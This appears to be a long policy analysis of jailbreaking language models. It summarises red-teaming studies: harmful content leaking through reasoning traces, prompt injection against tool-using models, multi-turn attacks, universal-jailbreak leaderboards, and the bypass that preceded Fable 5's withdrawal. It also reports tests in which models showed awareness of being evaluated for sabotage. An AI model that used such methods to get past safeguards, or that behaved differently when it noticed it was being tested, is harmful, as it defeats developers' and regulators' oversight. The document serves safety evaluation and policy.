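The clearest problem specific to reasoning models is that a model can write out dangerous instructions in its reasoning, known as a trace, and then refuse to answer. An attacker who can read the trace can get the instructions despite the refusal.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 12 open-weight reasoning models from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. When they graded only the final answers, longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models resisted harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, resisted about 70% of them at every length. When they graded the reasoning itself, resistance fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer.

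They explain this with simple probability. If each token has at least a small chance *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token in a trace of *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The formula probably exaggerates the danger once a trace reaches a firm decision to refuse, because later tokens may carry almost no risk. A single harmful word also doesn't amount to usable instructions. But the basic point is sound, because lengthening a trace can't reduce what it reveals.

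Hiding the reasoning trace solves only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide it, while open-weight models and some commercial services, such as xAI's Grok, have shown it. But attackers in a public competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding the trace also doesn't stop a model that uses tools while it reasons from taking a harmful action before it answers. When Wu and colleagues simulated this with prompt injections, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as they raised its reasoning limit from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

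### Do reasoning models stay jailbroken?

Failure First, a project that studies AI failures, makes the strongest claim about session persistence in its policy report *Cognitive Capture and Behavioral Phase Transitions*. The report describes a test on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After a successful jailbreak, the model complied with every later request across three scenes with different topics, while after a failed one it kept refusing. Failure First attributes this to reasoning models' tendency to stay consistent, and says ordinary models waver from turn to turn.

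This is very weak evidence for a rule covering every reasoning model. Testing one small model in three scenes can't establish how a leading model behaves over hundreds of turns. A perfect score also means little without many repetitions. If a model stayed jailbroken in ten sessions out of ten, the true rate could still be 75%. The contrast with ordinary models is doubtful too, because the jailbroken models that Yang and colleagues tested also tended to keep complying, and none was a reasoning model.

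In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for much longer. They tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests and had a second copy of each model play a persistent attacker. At first, 85% to 100% of replies were safe. The safe share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st.

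One of the three, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, and its safety did not decline unusually far. By the end, 28% of its replies to one request and 38% to the other were safe, compared with 22% and 44% for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller non-reasoning model. Salmani and Lewis relied on one automatic grader, and their attacker never stopped pushing, so their results combine the effect of continued pressure with any tendency to stay jailbroken. The attacker's messages generally became milder over time while the models' replies continued to get worse, which suggests that the history of a conversation matters. However, the mild messages may still have pursued the harmful goal in ways that the grader missed.

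Their averages can't rule out sudden collapses, because the average would still decline gradually if every conversation collapsed at a different point. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) provide a better check in *Old Habits Die Hard* because they looked at consecutive answers. They asked three open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a series of harmful questions without any jailbreak. After refusing one question, the models refused the next about 90% of the time. After complying with one, they complied with the next 67% to 70% of the time.

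If earlier answers had no effect, the two probabilities would add up to 1. They added up to nearly 1.6, so the effect was substantial, but the sum was well short of the 2 that all-or-nothing behaviour would require. With a 70% chance of complying with each question, a model that had just complied would comply with the next ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

Even 1.6 probably overstates the influence of earlier answers. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and a model would tend to treat similar questions alike even if it had no memory. When they held the question fixed on a Llama model and varied only what came before, the total was between 1.05 and 1.17. When they shuffled the topics, most of the effect disappeared. A real jailbreak might persist longer than ordinary compliance, because the jailbreak itself stays in the conversation.

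Reasoning could still make jailbreaks more persistent. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine reasoning models defended correct answers against repeated pressure better than GPT-4o. That test concerned facts, not harmful requests, but a model that is reluctant to abandon a correct answer might also be reluctant to leave a jailbroken role. So far, though, researchers have found persistence in both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and nobody has shown that it is generally worse in reasoning models.

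### What special rules would cost

Failure First recommends that regulators require periodic safety probes, which it calls "heartbeats", for reasoning models in robots and other high-risk uses. During a session, the system would secretly ask the model a harmful question that it should refuse. If the model complied, the system would end the session and start a new one with an empty memory.

A probe has to include the conversation so far, or it would test a fresh model that nobody has jailbroken. In a long session, developers would have to pay for the model to process a lot of text again, although they can reduce the cost by storing some of the earlier work. False alarms would annoy more people. If a model that has not been jailbroken fails 1% of probes and the system runs ten per session, almost one innocent session in ten would end abruptly.

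Standard probes could also miss jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues got far more harmful answers to related follow-up questions than to unrelated ones, and Simhi and colleagues found that a change of topic weakened the influence of earlier answers. A model that is helping with a cyberattack might therefore refuse a standard question about poison and pass the probe. To prevent this, the system would need to adapt each probe to the conversation. It would probably be simpler to have a classifier read the whole conversation and look for misuse, which would work equally well for ordinary models.

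Forced resets clear the conversation after a fixed number of steps, whether or not anyone suspects a jailbreak. Failure First suggests every 50 steps for physical systems such as robots. Resets would limit how long a jailbreak lasts, but they would also erase information that honest users need. An agent halfway through repairing a large program would have to rediscover what it had already tried. If it saved notes to avoid this, the notes might bring the jailbreak back.

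The benefit of a reset depends on how hard the model is to jailbreak again. An attacker who needs one or two turns, as Young's did on Kimi K2, would lose little time, while one who needs 17 would lose more. Resets therefore help most with models that already resist attacks fairly well. They make more sense as an automatic response to a suspected jailbreak than as a timer for everyone.

Better evidence supports limits on showing reasoning. Failure First cites research in which access to the reasoning trace cut the queries an attacker needed from about a thousand to a few dozen. It proposes that developers publish a measure of how much their traces help attackers, so that customers can choose models that reveal less. A stricter law could forbid companies from showing raw traces.

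A ban on showing reasoning traces to users would make mistakes harder to catch. A programmer can sometimes see from the trace that a model has misunderstood a task, and an outside researcher can check it for signs of manipulation. The ban would change little at companies that already hide their traces, and nobody could enforce it on people who run open-weight models themselves. A company could instead screen the trace with the same classifier that checks the answer, show users a summary, and give evaluators the full text in confidence. Screening thousands of extra tokens would cost money and slow the display, but honest users would lose much less than under a ban.

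One special testing rule already seems justified. If users can see the reasoning, a tester should count dangerous material there as a successful jailbreak, even when the final answer is a refusal. This would add little work beyond grading the reasoning. Lawmakers would not need to define "reasoning model", because they could require testers to examine everything a user can see.

### An experiment that could settle it

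A legal category for reasoning models would be useful if regulators could infer something important about a model's safeguards from the fact that it reasons. To find out, researchers need to vary only the reasoning. They could attack a dozen hybrid models from several developers, testing each with reasoning off, short and long while keeping its parameters, instructions and classifiers the same. They would then repeat the test without the classifiers.

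Testers would get equal time and money for each setting and could adapt their attacks to it, including by using techniques designed for reasoning models. Otherwise, testing only general attacks would make reasoning look too safe, and testing only specialised attacks would make it look too dangerous. Graders who did not know the setting would judge the answer and the reasoning trace separately. They would also assess how much the material would help a criminal, since a longer answer is not necessarily more dangerous.

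To measure session persistence, the researchers would ask a fixed set of follow-up questions after each successful jailbreak, and ask the same questions in a new session. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the jailbreak carried over. They could then check whether it carried over more with reasoning on. Half of the follow-ups should change the subject, because Failure First's claim depends on jailbreaks persisting after a change of topic.

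The test would have to be fairly large. Young's 100 requests per model were enough to detect a 55-point gap, but reliably telling a 40% success rate from a 50% one takes about 400 requests per setting. The automated part would still be affordable, since Young spent roughly $2,400 on all ten models. Skilled human testers would cost much more, so they might attack only a few models.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* comes closest to this design. It tested ten models with both fast and slow reasoning and found no single consistent effect. A larger experiment would support a separate legal category if reasoning changed resistance to jailbreaks in the same direction in nearly every model, and by more than the usual difference between developers. For instance, if long reasoning made 11 of 12 models at least 20 points easier to jailbreak, legislators would have good grounds to require extra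 safeguards whenever long reasoning was switched on.

The existing comparisons make that outcome unlikely. Reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to a criminal with a difficult problem, but a law based on dangerous capabilities would cover this directly. A law based on the "reasoning model" label would also be easy to avoid, because a developer could sell a hybrid model with reasoning switched off and let customers turn it on.

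## Can jailbreak resistance be measured well enough to decide a release?

A government or auditor with the power to hold back a model needs a test result to act on. Testers measure jailbreak resistance by how often attacks succeed, how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, or how much an attacker would have to spend. Any of these measures can distinguish a badly defended model from a well-defended one, but none can show that a model is safe.

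### Success rates, hours and dollars

Attack success rate is the easiest measure to calculate but the hardest to compare. A tester sends a model harmful requests, each combined with a jailbreak, and calculates the share that succeed. Suppose she tries ten jailbreaks on each of 100 requests, and exactly one works for each request. The success rate is 10% if she counts attempts and 100% if she counts requests, and she could publish either figure.

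Testers also apply different standards for what counts as a successful jailbreak, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. In one case cited in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), stricter grading alone cut the share of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo counted as successful from 93% to 69%.

The time experts need to jailbreak a system is closer to what a government wants to know, because a determined criminal won't stop after one refusal. AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse and found that this time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, or roughly 40-fold. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, while the second required a new universal jailbreak.

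That progress was very uneven. Davies says that one model took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Even for recent models, the time could be 30 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the developer. AISI adds that some malicious requests within a defended category got an answer without any jailbreak. A single figure for a whole model would not show these differences. Regulators can't use capability as a substitute measure either, since it barely predicts resistance.

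Davies calls the time it takes to break a defence a "pretty rough metric". It depends on how skilled the attackers are and what they have learned from similar models. It usually comes from one team attacking once, so nobody knows whether another team would have needed 3 hours or 30. Attackers also improve, so seven hours in 2026 may indicate a much stronger defence than seven hours did in 2025.

Testers can compare attacks that use people with attacks that use computers by measuring both in money. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is roughly the price of trying one candidate divided by the share of candidates that work. If each candidate costs $4 to try and one in 20 works, an attacker will spend $80 on average. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the tools. It also rises if the developer charges more for access, which makes the model look safer without improving its safeguards.

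### What a clean record proves

If a tester makes 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and they all fail, the true success rate per attempt may still be above zero. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

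Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and an attacker makes 5,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. A model can therefore get a perfect test result and still be almost certain to fail against an attacker only slightly more persistent than the tester. To be confident that this attacker had no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need nearly 300,000 failed attempts in a row.

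Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the estimate wrong in either direction. Many of the 3,000 attempts will be variations on a few ideas. If they use only 30 different techniques, the tester may learn little more than they would from 30 attempts, and up to 10% of similar techniques could work. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts should be better than their first. But the developer may ban an attacker long before the five-thousandth attempt.

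Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the same arithmetic would give an attacker seeking chemical weapons help an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on Astra. That difference is useful, but neither rate is low enough to stop a patient person from getting one harmful answer. A weapons project would need many such answers, which gives the model's developer more opportunities to notice.

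### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

Buyers can't use AISI's public comparisons to choose a model because AISI doesn't name the systems in them. FAR.AI's leaderboard does name systems. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave complains that people put enormous effort into measuring what models can do and almost none into measuring whether their safeguards hold.

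Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million attacks. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They used 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

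| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards were the cheapest to break, at $24. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none was on its successor, Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI had apparently strengthened its biological safeguards while leaving those in the other domains about as weak as before,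 or weaker.

The ranking looks sound. Random and expert-designed attacks exposed the same weak points in Grok and Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings of every combination of model and domain). Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. Grading errors could hardly explain a more than hundredfold gap in cost.

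The exact counts are less reliable. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human judgments of 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, including 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, and Grok 4.5's good result for biology is less reliable than its bad result for cyber.

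The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also leave room for universal attacks that the test missed. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks is universal, up to 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be, which is 300,000 out of 100 million. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit and assumes that the attacker searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they are expensive to run, although they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI says that its result "is not a certificate of safety".

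Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, told WIRED that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security" because jailbreaks vary in severity. He is right that severity varies. Outside experts reviewed half of the requests to make sure they were harmful, but the people who checked the graders were jailbreak specialists. They judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a scientist to assess, but could not judge whether its instructions would work. The 231 jailbreaks are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Gemini is. However, Shah's objection doesn't explain why attacks that two competitors blocked succeeded against Gemini.

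Other tests can rank models differently. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* listed GPT-5.4 as slightly more vulnerable than Grok 4.20, with 492 of 1,385 attempts succeeding against GPT-5.4 and 465 of 1,385 against Grok 4.20. Both models are older than those FAR.AI compared, and a difference of 27 could easily be chance. Still, a buyer who saw only this list might conclude that OpenAI and SpaceXAI defended their models about equally well.

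### Why GPT-5.6 Sol did well in one test and badly in another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for security flaws and developed exploits, without seeming to reduce its ability.

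The two results are compatible because the testers had different access and methods. OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. AISI could also see immediately how the classifiers had scored each attempt, and could change its attacks as it learned. FAR.AI had only the access that any paying customer has, and it chose its attacks in advance.

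Timing may also have mattered. OpenAI worked to block the particular jailbreaks AISI reported before launch, and FAR.AI tested Sol a few days after launch. Sol was probably somewhat harder to jailbreak by then, although AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

A real criminal is somewhere between FAR.AI's testers and AISI's. He can't see the classifier scores, but he may have months to work and can adapt his attacks. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that easy, widely known techniques will achieve little against Sol. AISI's result suggests that he could eventually succeed if he is skilled and OpenAI doesn't catch him first. A law that banned any model with a universal jailbreak would have allowed Sol on FAR.AI's evidence but banned it on AISI's. Such a law would have to specify who attacks the model, what they know about its safeguards and how long they have.

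OpenAI's own figures have a similar limit. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, it completed none. That last result applies to only one attack, and AISI's work shows that others existed.

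The system card also helps to explain why AISI succeeded in cyber. In OpenAI's test of difficult cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological ones but only 80.6% of the dangerous cyber ones. Anyone deciding on a release from the biological figure alone would have missed the weaker cyber defence.

### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons published the first complete version of its jailbreak benchmark, which could become a shared standard for the industry. Maple and colleagues used it to test eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent each request first in its plain form and then altered with known jailbreaks. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the altered ones. This difference of 7.57 percentage points is the "resilience gap".

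Comparing the same requests with and without a jailbreak is useful because it separates the attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers without a jailbreak, at 1.56%, but the largest increase under attack, to 16.67%. A tester who used only plain requests would have thought it the safest category.

For three models, however, the gap was negative, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. One was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though FAR.AI's stress test had found that an attacker could easily reuse a single attack on it across many harmful requests. The benchmark sends one fixed message per attempt, and its attacks may not have suited this model. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may also fail to understand an altered request or refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak, or that the grader may misread a disguised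 answer. They don't yet know which explanation is right, so a regulator who took the negative gap as evidence of strong safeguards would be mistaken.

Grading is an even bigger problem. Maple and colleagues checked their automatic grader against 859 answers that people had labelled. It passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If they did, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 37.9% unsafe, twice the average the benchmark recorded under attack. The grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the full set, but that share is unknown, so nobody can calculate the true rate of unsafe answers.

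MLCommons tries to limit the effect of grader error by comparing each model with a reference model. A model earns "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's, and "Poor" if it is at least three times as high. The grader's errors cancel out in this comparison if the grader is equally wrong about every model.

Pal found evidence that automatic graders make more errors on some models than on others. He gave 12 models 400 harmful requests, first plain and then inside published jailbreaks, and one person rechecked a tenth of the automatic grader's decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement between the person and the grader was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the least resistant. Across the 12 models, agreement fell as the share of successful attacks rose,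 with a very strong correlation of −0.96.

One likely reason is that weak models give more confused answers, which are harder to classify. Pal therefore recalculated the results as if the grader had been wrong every time it counted a confused answer as a success. Large models still looked much safer than small ones, but Qwen2.5-0.5B moved from most vulnerable to third most vulnerable. This suggests that large differences between models can remain despite bad grading, while small ones may not. The person rechecked only about 80 answers per model, so the exact agreement scores are uncertain.

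### The same model in a different job

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role and tone. Testers often leave this out. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, studied how much a system prompt affects jailbreak resistance. They prepared jailbreaks for seven open-weight models in their default state, then sent the same jailbreaks after instructing each model to adopt a personality, such as a conscientious or extraverted one. These instructions contained nothing about safety.

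Giving a model a personality changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. For one Llama model, an attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% of requests. For another model and attack, it fell from 54% to as little as 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak than it was by default. No personality was reliably safe or dangerous, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by forbidding one. Role instructions that real users had shared had a similar effect. In one test, they changed the default success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points. Without a jailbreak, no model complied with a harmful request under any personality.

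The seven models are small, date from 2023 and 2024, and ran without classifiers. A well-defended commercial system probably varies less, because its classifiers keep working whatever role the model plays. But a hospital that tells its assistant to act as an experienced nurse can't be sure the developer's test result still applies. A tester could repeat some of the attacks under several ordinary system prompts and report the worst result as well as the average. The hospital's supplier should also test the finished assistant.

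### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model refuses more often when it notices a test, the results will overstate how well it resists real attackers.

OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed some awareness of the test in 3.2% of ordinary cases and in 9% of cases where AISI had placed it in the middle of sabotage already under way. OpenAI also reports that in Apollo Research's tests, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that this may not be an improvement, since Sol might recognize tests just as often but mention it less. In one of Apollo's assessments, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

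None of these were jailbreak tests, so they don't establish how much evaluation awareness distorts jailbreak results. It should cast much more doubt on failed attacks than on successful ones, which is another reason to trust a bad result more than a good one. If a tester extracts instructions for a weapon, the safeguards have failed, whether or not the model noticed it was being tested. If the attack fails, the model may have refused only because the request looked artificial, and a criminal with a more natural request might succeed.

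A classifier trained on the same sort of artificial requests that testers use may perform better in tests than in practice. MLCommons and Gray Swan keep their test material private, partly so that developers can't train on it.

Real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as a test. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this and had the new model rewrite the final reply. From these replies, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its rules on harassment. This method is good for estimating common kinds of misuse but much less useful for universal jailbreaks, because past conversations won't contain attacks that nobody has invented yet.

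### What regulators could do with the results

Current tests are good enough to rank models when the gap is large, such as $58 versus $14,000, but a difference such as 34% versus 36% is too small to justify choosing one supplier over another. A ranking is fair only if every model faces the same attacks and graders. Models should also be ranked separately in each domain, because a combined ranking could let a company hide weak cyber safeguards behind strong biological ones.

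Tests are best used in a release decision to support a minimum standard. A successful attack proves that someone can jailbreak the model, but a failed one proves very little, so it makes sense to block releases for bad results without treating good results as proof of safety. Timm and colleagues propose a standard made up of known types of attack that some leading developers already block. A developer that fails therefore can't claim that the problem is unsolvable. A government could reasonably delay a very capable model until it passes. In July 2026, this rule would have caught Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

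Such a standard also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, like the one in China's rules for chatbots. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests under attack and for answering harmless ones.

The pass mark also needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose a law allows attacks to succeed on at most 5% of requests, and a tester records 20 successes on 400 requests. The measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%, so the same model could pass one test and fail the next. Regulators should order a larger test when a result is close to the limit, and they should update the attacks regularly so that developers can't pass by blocking only a published list.

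After release, regulators could use the same tests to decide when to re-examine a model. If a team needs seven hours to jailbreak a model in March and 20 minutes in September, either attackers have found a better technique or an update has weakened the safeguards. Both are good reasons for a full retest, even though the measured times are imprecise.

No current test could justify a guarantee that a model will resist jailbreaks, or a licence that depends on a very low probability of failure. Researchers could check whether test scores predict resistance after release by recording the scores of 30 models at release and counting the serious jailbreaks people report for each over the following year. If models with higher scores consistently had fewer jailbreaks, regulators could rely on those scores more. The study would need disclosure statistics that companies don't currently publish, and it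 would have to adjust for how hard people had tried to attack each model.

It would also help if several expert teams attacked the same model independently, with equal access. If they all needed between five and ten hours, expert time would be a fairly dependable measure of the model's defences. If one team needed an hour and another needed 40, the result would mostly reflect differences between the teams, and a regulator would have to plan for the fastest one.

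## When does a jailbreak justify withdrawing a model?

Delaying a model's release mostly inconveniences the developer, but withdrawing it after release also affects everyone who has started to rely on it. The US government first withdrew a widely used public model, Fable 5, in June 2026. Evidence published since then suggests that the jailbreak did not justify the shutdown, although officials had better reasons to worry about Mythos 5.

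### From release to shutdown and back

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly reported this to Anthropic.

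*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

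Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both versions could be partly true, because nearly three hours passed between the 2:30 deadline and the arrival of the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m.

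Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. No developer could have met that demand, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) suggested at the time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that same month, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof, works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

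The government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June, it let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. The model had been public for three days before it was withdrawn.

The shutdown affected people outside the United States. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes British MP Al Carns, who said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Even a justified withdrawal would have given other countries a reason to depend less on American models.

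### Is a conversation with a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent these letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

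Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that could reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence. But that concern is an odd reason to refuse access to people such as a Canadian office worker.

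It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, the standard example being a foreign engineer who reads source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its code or parameters. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress in June would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The department's position was strongest for any foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the parameters directly.

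Its best argument for controlling ordinary access involves distillation, training one model on another's answers. If a Chinese laboratory can copy some of Fable 5's abilities by asking it enough questions, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of slow, difficult copying has therefore not been enough to bring software under those rules in the past. This reading of the existing rules is convincing, but Congress could reasonably decide that distillation is dangerous enough to need a new rule.

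The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. This theory would cover a few especially dangerous answers, but it fits the June letter badly because the letter restricted whole models and identified no controlled item.

There is also a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation technology company, sued the US government on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export.

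In November, the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, but it doesn't settle the question either. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use these chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule addresses hardware, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. But it is public, applies to a whole industry and specifies the countries it covers, none of which is true of the June letter.

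### What officials feared

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If a jailbreak removed Fable 5's safeguards completely, anyone with an account could use those abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any future model at that level would have to go through the government first, so that agencies could strengthen their defences. The official's explanation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the government singled out one company, provided the jailbreak gave access to those abilities.

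Officials had also begun to distrust how Anthropic chose the users of its restricted models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was urging emergency export controls by the time Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak was probably not the only cause of the order.

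Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan cites a report that they suspected such a group was already using Amazon's jailbreak. The public has seen no evidence for either suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak. The two suspicions would call for different remedies. If a hostile group had used the jailbreak on Fable 5, a short shutdown could have been justified while Anthropic blocked it. If the group had gained access to Mythos 5 through a partner, the remedy would have been to find and close that partner's account, and better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have helped.

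Some officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said the company's reaction had led to the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic could probably have avoided the worst of the crisis by offering a brief, partial pause. But a company's overconfidence doesn't make its model more dangerous, and a government shouldn't withdraw a product because of a chief executive's tone.

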